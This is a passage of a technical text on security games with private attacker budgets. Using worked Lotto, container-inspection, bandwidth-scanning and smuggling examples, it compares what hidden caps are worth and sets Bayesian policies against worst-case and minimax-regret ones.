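The published definition of R1 needs a correction when p is below 1/4, because R1 then overlaps R4. Suppose the defender has a budget of 1, the attacker has either 4 or 0.8, and p = 0.05. The R1 formula gives the attacker a share of 0.48, while the R4 formula gives 0.43. The R4 formula is correct, because the R1 formula assigns the strong attacker twice the total value of the sites.

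### A worked case

Take the fourth row of the table, where the defender has a budget of 1 and the attacker has 4 or 0.8 with equal probability. The attacker's expected share depends on what the defender knows and on whether the budget varies:

- 0.70 if the budget is private;
- about 0.64 if the defender learns it before acting (the public-cap benchmark);
- about 0.79 if the attacker always has the average of 2.4 (the mean-cap benchmark).

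#### Private budget: 0.70

The defender sends an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The strong attacker sends between 2 and 6, averaging 4, and always wins. The weak attacker stays away 20% of the time and otherwise sends between 0 and 2, which gives it a share of 0.4. Since the two types are equally likely, the attacker's average share is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70.

The defender cannot gain by fighting the strong attacker. Each unit of force it sends, up to 2, raises its overall chance of winning by 0.2, because it beats the weak attacker more often. Above 2 it already beats the weak attacker every time, and each further unit adds only 0.125. Since the defender has just 1 unit on average, it should spend all of it in the range up to 2, where each unit adds more.

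The strong attacker does not need all of its budget. It could beat the defender by sending barely more than 2, but if it always did so, the defender would gain by sending a little more. The strong attacker prevents this by spreading its force up to 6. A high budget of 3.25 would be just enough to do this, and a larger one would not increase the attacker's share.

#### Public budget: about 0.64

If the defender learns that the attacker's budget is 0.8, it plays as before, and the weak attacker's share is still 0.4. If it learns that the budget is 4, it sends nothing three quarters of the time and between 0 and 8 otherwise. It then wins one contest in eight, which lowers the strong attacker's share from 1 to 0.875. The attacker's average share is 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6375.

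Only the strong attacker therefore benefits from secrecy, because the defender is preparing for a weak one. Secrecy cannot lower the attacker's average share, because a defender that learns the budget can ignore that information.

This benefit disappears if the weak attacker has no force. If the budgets are 4 and 0, the attacker's share is 0.4375 whether the budget is private or public. A token force is enough to beat an attacker with none, so the defender can use almost its entire budget against the strong attacker.

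#### Average budget: about 0.79

An attacker that always has 2.4 gets 1 − 1/4.8, or about 0.79, even though the defender knows its budget. It does better than the attacker with the private budget because extra force adds more to the payoff when an attacker is weak than when it is strong, and an attacker that has 4 on some occasions and 0.8 on others cannot move its surplus to the occasions when it is weak.

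Paarporn and colleagues prove in the 2021 version that an attacker never does better with a private random budget than with the average of that budget for certain. An attacker with 2.4 can toss a coin and play as if it had 4 or 0.8. The Lotto rule allows this because the attacker's force still averages 2.4, and another strategy may do better.

#### Changing the probabilities

The defender in this example needs only a rough prior. If the probability of a strong attacker is below 8/13 (about 0.62), the defender sends between 0 and 2. Between 8/13 and 3/4, it contests both attackers, and above 3/4, it responds to the average budget.

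The defender's policy changes abruptly at a probability of 3/4. Just below this threshold, the defender always sends something, but more than 1.6 only 6% of the time. Just above it, the defender sends nothing 69% of the time and otherwise draws an amount between 0 and 6.4. The attacker's share is about 0.84 on both sides of the threshold, so a small error in the prior reduces the defender's share very little.

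### When every player's budget is private

Adamo and Matros (2009), in *A Blotto game with Incomplete Information*, study a contest in which any number of players compete for several prizes without knowing each other's budgets. Each player's budget is drawn independently from the same known distribution, and the player must allocate all of it.

Under a condition on the distribution, each player divides its budget in proportion to the values of the prizes, without randomising. With prizes worth 0.75 and 0.25, a player with a budget of 0.8 sends 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Everyone follows the same rule, so the player with the largest budget wins every prize.

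This simple rule is common knowledge but the budgets are not, so rivals cannot predict the amounts. If budgets were known, the rule would fail, because a rival could calculate each amount and beat it wherever that took the fewest resources. In Paarporn and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the defender's budget, so the defender has to randomise to stay unpredictable.

The rule is an equilibrium if G is concave, where G(x) is the probability that every rival has a budget below x. If all rivals divide their budgets in proportion to the prizes' values, a player that sends an amount a to a prize worth W wins it with probability G(a/W). Its expected payoff is the sum of W × G(a/W) over all prizes. Because G is concave, each extra unit sent to a prize adds less than the one before, so the player does best to divide its own budget in proportion too. A player with budget x then expects a payoff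 of G(x).

In an example by Adamo and Matros, each rival has a budget below t with probability t^(2/3), for t between 0 and 1. With one rival, G(t) = t^(2/3), which is concave. A player with a budget of 0.8 expects 0.86 from dividing it proportionally, but only 0.84 from putting 0.75 on the larger prize to be sure of winning it. With two rivals, G(t) = t^(4/3), which is convex. The same player now expects 0.74 from proportional division and 0.78 from making sure of the larger prize, so proportional division is no longer an equilibrium. Adamo and Matros note that, for any given budget distribution, G is no longer concave once there are enough players.

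### What changes when the cap is hard

A cap on a smuggler's hold or an intruder's radio applies every time, but the Lotto rule limits only the average amount the attacker sends. In the worked case, the attacker with a budget of 4 sometimes sends 6. With only a few sites, letting the attacker exceed the cap in this way can change the answer completely.

In the Colonel Blotto game with two equally valuable sites, a player with more than twice its opponent's budget can win both by dividing its force equally, because the opponent cannot match half of that force. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 therefore gets nothing against a defender with a budget of 1, whereas the Lotto rule gives it a share of 0.2. It gets that share by staying away most of the time and occasionally sending far more than 0.4.

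If the weaker player has more than half the stronger player's budget, it can usually win one site. Let A now be the smaller budget, B the larger, and q the integer part of B/(B − A). The weaker player's share is (1 − 1/q)/2, according to a solution that Gross and Wagner published in 1950 and Paarporn and colleagues restate. For an attacker with a budget of 0.8 and a defender with a budget of 1, q is 5 and the attacker's share is 0.4, the same as under the Lotto rule.

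These results give different answers for the worked case:

| Attacker's budget | Lotto rule | Two sites, hard budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0.8, private | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 or 0.8, public | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Always 2.4 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

With hard budgets, an attacker with 4 can send 2 to each site, and a defender with 1 cannot win either. The defender should therefore prepare for the weak attacker whether or not it knows the budget, so secrecy does not help the attacker. An attacker that always has 2.4 can also win both sites by sending 1.2 to each.

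The rule that a random budget never does better than a fixed budget equal to its average also fails. Suppose the defender has a budget of 1, and the attacker has 0.9 half the time and nothing otherwise. When the attacker has 0.9, q is 10 and its share is 0.45, so it averages 0.225 even if the defender always learns the budget. An attacker that always has 0.45 gets nothing, and it cannot imitate the attacker with the random budget because it can never send 0.9.

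The Lotto rule is more realistic when there are many sites, because large and small deployments tend to cancel out. If the defender in the worked case draws its force for each of several equally valuable sites independently, the standard deviation of its total force is about 41% of its budget with two sites but only about 6% with 100. The Lotto solution is therefore a reasonable guide for an agency with many sites, but not for one with only two.

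## What it is worth to learn the cap or to keep it secret

A defender may be able to pay an informant to reveal the attacker's cap, and an attacker may be able to pay to keep it hidden. We judge either price by comparing the hidden-cap game with the public-cap benchmark, in which both players learn the cap before they act.

### Why free information cannot hurt in a zero-sum game

Let v be the defender's expected loss when the cap is hidden, and let x* be one of its equilibrium strategies. In a zero-sum game, x* keeps the expected loss at or below v against every plan the attacker could adopt. Suppose the defender learns the cap for free, and the attacker knows this. The defender gains strategies that depend on the cap, but it can still play x* whatever it learns. Since the attacker has the same plans as before, x* still keeps the expected loss at or below v. The value of the new game is the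 smallest expected loss the defender can guarantee, so it cannot exceed v.

The proof relies on the guarantee that x* provides against any attacker behaviour. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) warns that the usual argument from one-person decisions, that people can always ignore what they learn, does not carry over directly to games. An opponent who expects the defender to use the information may behave differently, even if the defender ignores it. In a zero-sum game this change does not harm the defender, because the guarantee still holds.

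In other games, more information can do harm. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) retells an example by Bassan and colleagues in which two players guess the colour of a card aloud, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the other colour and each earns $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and earn $2 each.

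The bandwidth game can behave the same way if the attacker's reward U is much larger than the damage V. An example is U = 5, V = 1, F = 0.5, C_I = 0.1 and C_S = 0.75, with scan widths from 0.01 to 0.4 and a cap equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.4.

- If the cap is hidden, the defender scans 0.18. The weaker attacker uses 0.15, the stronger one uses 0.35, and the defender's payoff is −0.0525.
- If the cap is public, the defender scans 0.01 against the weaker attacker and 0.38 against the stronger one, which cuts its use to 0.25. The defender's average payoff falls to −0.058.

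With these numbers, the defender profits from heavy use. At the hidden-cap equilibrium, an extra unit of use by the stronger attacker brings in 0.5 in expected fines and adds only 0.12 in expected damage. Once the defender knows that the cap is high, the attacker expects a wide scan and uses less. The defender would like to promise to ignore what it knows, but the attacker would have no reason to believe that promise.

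### What different leaks are worth in the container game

In the two-container game with s = 3/4, learning the cap saves the defender 0.125 items on average, as calculated earlier. The whole saving comes from the large attacker, which gets 1 item through instead of 1.5. The small attacker has an even chance of being caught whether or not the defender knows the cap, so it gets 0.5 items through on average in both cases.

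When s is below 1/2, the small attacker gains from secrecy. The defender always opens A, so an item in B always gets through, whereas a defender that knew the attacker was small would find it half the time. Knowing the cap is worth (1 − s)/2 items to the defender when s is above 1/2 and s/2 when s is below 1/2, with a maximum of 0.25 items at s = 1/2. Secrecy helps the less common type because the defender fits its policy to the more common one.

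The value of a leak also depends on what the attacker knows about it. The next table includes an informant who names the right cap 70% of the time.

| What the defender learns, at s = 3/4 | Expected undetected items |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| A 70% tip that the attacker also sees | 0.75 |
| A 70% tip that the attacker does not see | 0.68 |
| The cap, and the attacker knows this | 0.625 |
| The cap, and the attacker does not suspect it | 0.50 |

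A tip that both players see is worthless. Even after the informant says "large", the attacker's cap is small with probability 0.56, so the defender still tosses a coin.

If only the defender sees the tip, it can always open A after "large" and open A with probability 2/7 after "small". It still opens A half the time against a small attacker, because the informant sometimes reports a small attacker as "large". Against a large attacker, it opens A 79% of the time instead of 50%. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) gives the general rule that, in zero-sum games, a player does better when its own information improves or its opponent's gets worse.

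The last row is not an equilibrium, because the attacker still plays as if the defender doesn't know the cap. The attacker hides a small load in B two thirds of the time, and the defender, knowing that the load is small, always opens B. An undiscovered leak is therefore worth twice as much as a known one, but only until the attacker notices how often the defender is right.

### Who gains from secrecy in the bandwidth game

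In the main bandwidth example, with a fine of 0.25, making the cap public raises the defender's payoff from about −0.087 to −0.080. It affects attackers very differently.

| Attacker's cap | Scan, cap hidden | Scan, cap public | Attacker's payoff, hidden | Attacker's payoff, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.039 | 0.252 | 0.01 | −0.049 | 0.021 |
| 0.10 | 0.252 | 0.01 | −0.033 | 0.052 |
| 0.16 | 0.252 | 0.30 | −0.025 | −0.045 |
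| 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.30 | −0.023 | −0.044 |

Attackers with caps above 0.15 gain from secrecy because the defender scans less than it would if it knew their caps. Attackers with caps below 0.15 face 25 times as much scanning as they would if the defender knew their caps.

Attackers do worse on average when their caps are secret, with a payoff of −0.029 compared with −0.005 when caps are public. Both sides can gain from making caps public because the game is not zero-sum. Public caps lower the average scan, which saves the defender 0.030. An attacker choosing between secrecy and openness before learning its own cap would choose openness.

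When U = V, as in this game, making the cap public cannot hurt the defender. It never raises the attackers' mean use, so the defender gets the zero-sum gain from better information plus any benefit from lower use.

### What silence tells the defender

Suppose an attacker can prove its cap before the defender chooses a scan width, perhaps by having an outside laboratory certify its radio. Every attacker with a cap below 0.15 would offer proof, because proof cuts the scan to the minimum. The defender can then infer that any attacker without proof has a cap above 0.15, and scans 0.30. Strong attackers do equally well whether they prove their caps or stay silent. The result is the public-cap benchmark, which the defender reaches without paying an informant.

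If only some attackers can prove their caps, the others are worse off. Once about 44% of attackers can do so, enough weak ones have left the silent group for the defender to scan it at the full 0.30. A weak attacker that cannot prove its cap then faces a wider scan than it did when no attacker could.

A cap is hard to prove in practice because it is an upper limit. A smuggler can show that it has room for five kilograms by loading them, but it cannot easily show that it has no second boat. The evidence that is easy to produce shows strength, which no attacker in this example wants to show.

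In the container game at s = 3/4, letting attackers prove their caps does not unravel secrecy. If every small attacker proved its cap, the defender would take silence to mean "large" and always open A. A small attacker could then stay silent and get its item through in B. In equilibrium, enough small attackers stay silent for the defender to keep tossing a coin, and the large attacker keeps its 1.5 items. Weak attackers reveal themselves in the bandwidth game because being suspected of strength hurts them, whereas in the container game that suspicion helps a small attacker by sending the inspector to the wrong container.

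### How much Customs loses by not seeing past shipments

In Hohzaki's 2012 study, Customs does not know how many chances the smuggler has left. The study also measures the value of this information. The smuggler sees every patrol, but Customs learns of a shipment only by capturing the smuggler, which ends the game.

Consider a game with three nights, two patrols and two chances to smuggle. The payoffs and probabilities, including a capture probability of 0.5, are the same as in the earlier two-night example from this study. Under Hohzaki's formulas, the smuggler ships on the first night with probability 0.236. If Customs patrols that night and catches nobody, the probability that the smuggler has used a chance is 0.118/0.882, or 13%. Customs loses 0.236 on average over the whole game, about 2% more than the 0.231 it would lose if it could see past shipments.

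Hohzaki repeats this comparison for games of three to five nights. The table gives the results for five nights. In each cell, the first figure is for a capture probability of 0.5 and the second for 0.2.

| Patrols | 2 smuggling chances | 3 smuggling chances | 4 smuggling chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0%, 0.3% | 1.6%, 1.1% | 1.7%, 2.2% |
| 2 | 5.0%, 0.7% | 2.6%, 2.3% | 1.3%, 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.8%, 1.3% | 2.5%, 4.2% | 0.3%, 4.5% |
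| 4 | 4.1%, 2.4% | 1.4%, 7.3% | 0%, 1.9% |

The 7.3% is the highest figure in the study. The extra loss is zero when the smuggler starts with one chance, because Customs can plan as if that chance remains, since its actions don't matter once the chance is gone. The extra loss is also zero when the smuggler starts with one chance for every night, because unused chances then expire and the number left always equals the number of nights left.

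Customs gains most from information when its enforcement capacity is moderate. It deters most smuggling anyway when it has many patrols and a high capture probability, and it can do little with what it learns when it has few patrols and a low capture probability.

The figures are rough because the algorithm rounds beliefs to the nearest fifth, and in four of the cases it switched back and forth between two answers. With five nights, one patrol, two chances and the higher capture probability, those answers are losses of 1.35 and 1.32, compared with 1.31 when Customs is informed, so the 3% in the table could be closer to 1%.

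The values are also low because Customs knows how many chances the smuggler had at the start. Suppose instead that two nights and one patrol remain, and Customs thinks the smuggler has two chances with probability 5/11 and one chance otherwise. With the same payoffs and the higher capture probability, Customs loses 0.455 on average, 11% more than the 0.409 it would lose if it knew the number.

Learning a limit on movement can be worth even more. In *A Search Game with Incomplete Information about Target's Energy*, Matsuo and Hohzaki model a target that moves between cells until its energy runs out. The searcher knows neither the target's starting point nor its energy, and spreads search effort over the cells. Effort z in the target's cell finds it with probability 1 − exp(−αz), where α is the search efficiency in that cell.

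With two cells, one unit of effort and α = 1, suppose the target starts in the first cell and is equally likely to have enough fuel to reach the second or none at all. The searcher should split its effort evenly, and finds either type with probability 0.39. If the searcher knew the tank was empty, it would put all its effort in the first cell and succeed with probability 0.63. Learning the fuel level therefore raises the average detection probability from 0.39 to 0.51, and only the target without fuel benefits from secrecy.

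### Beliefs that change during play

When the same attacker returns, its past actions are evidence about its cap. Bayesian equilibrium alone does not say what the defender should believe after each observation, so game theorists use a stricter concept for such games. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs that meet two conditions:

- At every point in the game, each player's strategy is a best response from then on, given its current beliefs.
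- Beliefs follow from the prior, the equilibrium strategies and the observed actions by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

The rule does not apply after an action that no type takes in equilibrium, because it would require dividing by zero. In its weakest form, the definition allows any belief in that case.

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, find such an equilibrium for an attacker that travels across a network to one of two goals. The defender watches each move and adds protection to the more likely goal in proportion to the attacker's new progress towards it, and otherwise protects the less likely goal. An attacker bound for the more likely goal then meets as much protection on average as if the defender knew its goal, on any route that avoids the other goal. As in the container game, only the less likely type can gain from secrecy.

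### The Aumann-Maschler theorem

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of long repeated games with one informed player in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to the synopsis of their book at the bookseller Blackwell's, the original problem was gradual disarmament with each side uncertain about the other's arsenal.

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault 2018) sets out the standard model of such games. Chance draws the informed player's type once, and the players repeat the same zero-sum game many times, both seeing all past actions. Let u(p) be the value of one round when the prior is p and the informed player must act the same way whatever its type, so that its actions reveal nothing. The theorem for this model is that, as the number of rounds grows, the average value per round tends to cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest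 concave function that is nowhere below u.

The informed player can secure this amount by choosing how much information to reveal at the start and revealing nothing afterwards. In one of Renault's examples, it gets 0 by revealing either everything or nothing, but 1 by choosing its first action so that the opponent becomes 75% sure of one type or the other.

The informed player cannot get more in the long run, because using its information moves the opponent's belief. That belief is a probability whose expected change is always zero, so it eventually settles. From then on, the informed player acts almost as if it knew nothing. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) gives the general bound on the extra benefit from shorter games, which totals at most a constant times √N over N rounds.

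The theorem depends on averaging payoffs over time. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) considers other criteria that depend only on long-run behaviour, such as whether breakthroughs occur often enough. The informed player can still guarantee cav u and no more, but the opponent may have no single strategy that holds the informed player to that amount, so the game may have no value.

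Some secrets remain valuable no matter how many rounds are played. Another of Renault's examples is equivalent to a game in which an attacker wants one of two sites, each equally likely, and gets 1 by attacking it while the defender is at the other. In a single round, the attacker attacks the site it wants and succeeds half the time. If it did this in every round, the defender would soon guard that site. In the long run, the attacker does best by tossing a coin to choose a site each round. This earns it an average of 1/4 per round, whereas an attacker with a known target would earn 0.

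### Why a large smuggler cannot stay hidden for long

Suppose the players repeat the container game and the defender sees the contents of both containers after each round. To keep its cap secret, the large attacker must act exactly like a small one and never hide more than one item. The defender can then hold it to 0.5 items per round by tossing a coin to choose which container to inspect, so u = 0.5 for every s above 0. At s = 0 there is no small type to imitate, and u = 1. The smallest concave function above these values is the straight line 1 − s/2, which equals 0.625 at s = 3/4. This is the same as when the cap is public, so secrecy has no long-run value here.

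We can also solve the game exactly for any number of rounds T when s = 3/4. The defender tosses a coin until it sees more than one item in a round, and always opens A after that. A small attacker gets 0.5 per round. A large one gets 0.5 in each round in which it pretends to be small, 1.5 in the round in which it first fills both containers, and 1 in each later round. It therefore does best to fill both at once, and the average loss per round is

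0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + 0.5/T) = 0.625 + 0.125/T.

The secret is worth 0.125 items in total, however long the game lasts. The attacker can guarantee this amount by using its one-round equilibrium plan in the first round and its known-cap plans afterwards. The average loss per round therefore falls from 0.75 in a one-round game to 0.6875 in a two-round game and 0.6375 in a ten-round game.

In this equilibrium, the defender is sure that the attacker is small after one item in the first round, and sure that the attacker is large after three. If both containers are empty, Bayes' rule does not determine the defender's belief, and the defender can keep tossing a coin.

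The standard theorem assumes that every type has the same actions, but a small attacker cannot fill both containers. Harsanyi's device of assigning a very low payoff to impossible actions solves this problem. With that penalty, u still never rises above 1 − s/2, because a defender that opens A with probability 1 − s/2 limits any plan that ignores the type to that amount. This secret is so short-lived because the caps are nested. A large attacker can imitate a small one only by giving up the advantage of being large, whereas the attacker with a hidden target can imitate the other type and still hit the site it wants a quarter of the time.

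A defender often sees only the container it opens. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) restates the theorem for players who receive signals instead of seeing actions. To stay hidden, the informed player then has to match the other type's signals rather than its actions, which may leave it more freedom. In the container game, this freedom does not raise the large attacker's long-run payoff. It could fill both containers on some nights and neither on others, but each container would have to hold an item as often as a small attacker's does, and a defender who chose which one to open by coin toss would still hold the attacker to 0.5.

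The defender learns more slowly. If a large attacker puts one item in each container every night, a defender that tosses a coin to choose which container to open finds an item every time. A small attacker that also chooses its container by coin toss would be caught five nights in a row with probability 1/32. To learn which attacker it faces, the defender must keep checking each container on some nights, because it gets no evidence from a container it never opens.

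The theorem does not cover Hohzaki's smuggler, whose remaining chances decrease and whose capture ends the game. It also assumes that the cap never changes. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) describes Renault's result that the long-run value still exists, in a very similar form, when a hidden state changes at random between rounds. If a different smuggler arrives at a port every night, with a cap drawn independently from the prior, the inspector learns nothing about tonight's cap from last night's shipment, so the secret is worth 0.125 items every night.

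## Choosing an inspection policy without trusting the distribution

The value of learning a cap, like every Bayesian equilibrium so far, depends on an assumed prior. Bayesian equilibrium requires the prior to be correct, both players to share it, and both to know that they share it. Smugglers hide their capacity so that customs cannot estimate it, which puts all three requirements in doubt.

### What the prior has to get right

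Past violations show an inspector how much attackers used, but not how much they could have used. In the bandwidth example, every attacker with a cap above 0.199 uses exactly 0.199, so even a complete record of intrusions could not show whether the largest cap is 0.2 or 0.3. The defender does not need to know this while scanning 0.252 of the band, because caps above 0.199 do not affect that policy. To evaluate a narrower scan, however, the defender needs to know how much spare capacity the attackers have. Real records are also incomplete, so McCann and Dahan had to assume that seizures were 10% of drug shipments.

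The usual argument for a common prior, which Hanson (2006) attributes to Aumann, is that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Any difference in beliefs must then come from a difference in information, which a player's type can record. *Data as Commodity* (2025) notes that players with a common prior cannot agree to disagree, and that they would never make a purely speculative bet, because one of them would have to expect to lose.

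Critics reject the common prior assumption. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) cites Savage's view that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in a claim. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let utilities differ between people but not probabilities. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (2019) drops the assumption by letting players learn from the same data with different rules. Customs and smugglers could then read the same seizure statistics, reach different conclusions and know that they disagree.

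Disagreement about the prior does little harm when only the attacker has private information, because a smuggler who knows its own cap only has to predict the inspection. An equilibrium also doesn't need a common prior to exist. Kojevnikov and Song (2025) write in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* that existence was already known for games with finitely many states of the world, and they extend the result to a more general class.

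In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy limits its loss even if the attacker predicts wrongly. The bandwidth game is not zero-sum, but a wrong prediction has little effect there. If attackers wrongly expected almost no scanning and all used their full caps, the defender's payoff from scanning 0.252 would fall only from −0.0872 to −0.0878. The defender therefore most needs its own prior to be correct.

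Some games have an equilibrium that holds for every prior, so the defender does not need to trust the distribution. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) looks for the exact conditions under which such an equilibrium exists. Network inspection against up to m* attacks has one, but the container game does not, so a defender in that game who distrusts the prior needs another rule for choosing a policy.

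### Guarding against the worst case

A worst-case policy minimises the expected loss against the cap that makes that loss largest. In the container game, opening A with probability x lets through an average of max(x, 1 − x) items from a small smuggler and 2 − x from a large one. The loss from the large smuggler is never smaller, so the worst-case policy minimises 2 − x by opening A every time, which limits the loss to one item.

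This policy guarantees a limit on the defender's loss without needing any data. A defender who could not survive a larger loss may reasonably want that guarantee.

The main objection is that the policy depends only on the most dangerous cap. If the cap limits only what the attacker can do, the largest cap is always the worst case, because a large attacker can do everything a small one can. In the General Lotto example with a defender budget of 1 and an attacker budget of 4 or 0.8, a worst-case defender always plays as if the attacker's budget were known to be 4. That cuts the strong attacker's share by 0.125. But the defender then usually sends nothing, so a weak attacker can win most contests with a very small force, and its share rises from 0.4 to 0.775. The defender loses three times as much against the weak attacker as it gains against the strong one, and it makes this trade even if strong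 attackers are extremely rare.

Worst-case policies also depend on how the defender measures performance. Suppose customs counts the items it finds instead of the items it misses, and every smuggler carries a full load. Customs finds min(x, 1 − x) items on average from a small smuggler and 1 + x from a large one. The worst case is now the small smuggler, who has little to find, and the best policy is to toss a coin. The Bayesian policy is the same under either measure, because found and missed items add up to the smuggler's load, which customs cannot influence. Missed items are the better measure here, since a small seizure from someone who carried little is not a failure.

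### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the difference between the loss a policy causes and the smallest loss the defender could have guaranteed if it had known the cap. A minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest possible regret.

In the container game, customs would miss an average of 0.5 items from a smuggler it knew to be small and 1 from one it knew to be large. If it opens A with probability x, where x is at least 1/2, its regret is x − 1/2 against a small smuggler and (2 − x) − 1 = 1 − x against a large one. If x is below 1/2, its regret against a large smuggler is above 0.5. The larger of the two regrets is therefore smallest at x = 3/4, where both equal 0.25. In the table, s is the prior probability that the smuggler is small.

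| Policy | Probability of opening A | Missed from small smuggler | Missed from large smuggler | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, missed items | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Worst case, found items | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian, s above 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, s below 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The regret policy does not depend on whether customs counts found or missed items, because the benchmark changes with the measure. It also gives weight to harm that the defender can prevent. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) shows why this matters in an example with three targets and one guard. If the first target is attacked, a guard reduces the defender's loss from 7 to 6. At the second, a guard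 turns a loss of 6 into a gain of 5, and at the third, a loss of 5 into a gain of 3. The worst-case policy always guards the first target, even though a guard there reduces the loss by only 1, and its largest regret is 11. The regret policy guards the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, which reduces the largest regret to 6.2.

The main objection to regret is that an option the defender never uses can change the defender's policy. Suppose customs could instead use a detector that finds a single item with probability 0.8 in either container, but finds nothing when both containers hold contraband. If customs knew the smuggler was small, it could use the detector to limit smuggling to 0.2 items instead of 0.5, so every policy that doesn't use the detector now has more regret against that type. The new minimax-regret policy never uses the detector, because it would miss all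 three of a large smuggler's items. Yet making the detector available lowers the probability of opening A from 0.75 to 0.6, which is hard to justify.

### A distribution-free equilibrium

The third alternative keeps equilibrium but drops the prior. *Robust games* (Radi, 2017) describes the model that Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced in 2006, in which players handle incomplete information by robust optimisation. They know which payoffs are possible but not how probable each one is. Each player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff, given the other's strategy. When the attacker's cap is private, each attacker type knows its own cap and plays a best response, so only the defender has to consider a worst case.

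This approach is strong because the defender plans against attackers who respond to its policy, and because both sides need to agree only on the list of possible caps. Radi extends the model from games written as tables to a broader class of payoffs. Games with continuous choices, such as the bandwidth game, need some extension of this kind.

In a zero-sum game, however, the defender gains nothing new, because its equilibrium strategy is also a worst-case policy and is just as pessimistic. If the defender switches to another strategy while the attackers keep theirs, its worst-case loss cannot fall, by the definition of equilibrium. If the attackers then adapt, the loss can only rise, so no other strategy has a smaller worst-case loss. In the container game, customs always opens A.

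The worst-case policy a defender would announce can differ from the distribution-free equilibrium when the game is not zero-sum. If the unit cost of scanning in the bandwidth example rises from 0.4 to 0.45, a worst-case defender who announces its scan chooses 0.30, while the distribution-free equilibrium is 0.25. The announcement makes strong attackers use less bandwidth, an effect that a defender in equilibrium cannot take into account.

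*Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) takes a position between this model and Harsanyi's by having players consider a set of distributions instead of a single one. Knowing the set can be enough to determine the policy. If customs is confident only that s is between 0.6 and 0.9, the least favourable value is 0.6, and customs should toss a coin. If the range extends below 1/2, customs should always open A.

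### Every policy implies a weighting

A Bayesian can reply that a policy chosen without stating a prior still implies one. In the container game, always opening A minimises the average loss if s is at most 1/2, and tossing a coin minimises it if s is at least 1/2. The regret policy, which opens A with probability 3/4, minimises it only if s is exactly 1/2, so choosing that policy amounts to treating the two types as equally likely. More generally, if the expected loss is convex in the defender's strategy, a policy minimises the average loss for some weighting of the caps unless another policy does strictly better against every cap. The Bayesian would rather choose the weights openly so that others can challenge them.

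This reply shows that weights exist, but not that they are beliefs, because the weights come from the stakes. Suppose container A had room for three items and the large smuggler carried four. The regret policy would then open A with probability 5/6. The only prior that justifies this puts the probability of a small smuggler at s = 2/3, up from 1/2, although customs has learned nothing about how common small smugglers are.

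An explicit prior need not reflect evidence either. Garnaev and Trappe (2022) assume that a scanner who does not spend resources on estimating unknown parameters relies on the principle of indifference, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. For a continuous cap, the result depends on the scale used to measure the cap. If all widths from 0.039 to 0.3 are equally likely, the average cap is 0.1695 and the defender scans 0.252 of the band. If all values of the logarithm of the width are equally likely, so that a cap is as likely to be between 0.05 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.2, the average is only 0.128. That is below the 0.15 at which scanning becomes worthwhile, so the defender scans 0.01.

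A defender with good data should use a prior, because the alternatives discard that information. At s = 0.9, the coin toss misses 0.6 items on average, the regret policy 0.8 and the worst-case policy 1. Nguyen likewise says in *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games* that the choice between robust and probabilistic methods generally depends on the data available.

### What a wrong prior costs in the bandwidth game

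Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2017) warn in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that an algorithm for choosing a defence can only be as good as the game it receives as input. The bandwidth example shows how much a wrong input can harm the defender. The defender believes that caps are uniform from 0.039 to 0.3 and scans a width of 0.252, but in fact every attacker has the same cap. The table assumes a fine of 0.25, no option to stay out, and attackers who respond to the width the defender actually scans.

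| Scan width | Rule that selects it | Payoff if every cap is 0.039 | Payoff if every cap is 0.3 | Payoff if the uniform prior is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | Worst case | −0.061 | −0.093 | −0.086 |
| 0.252 | Bayesian equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.097 | −0.087 |
| 0.155 | Minimax regret | −0.045 | −0.109 | −0.089 |
| 0.010 | Best against a cap of 0.039 | −0.029 | −0.134 | −0.093 |

If every cap is really 0.3, the defender gets about −0.097 instead of the −0.093 it could have had by scanning 0.30. The mistake increases the loss by 0.004, or less than 5%. If every cap is really 0.039, the mistake increases the loss by 0.027, nearly doubling it. Underestimating the attackers does little harm in the first case because the prior already leads to a wide scan, which makes strong attackers hold back. Overestimating them does more harm because the defender scans more than weak attackers justify.

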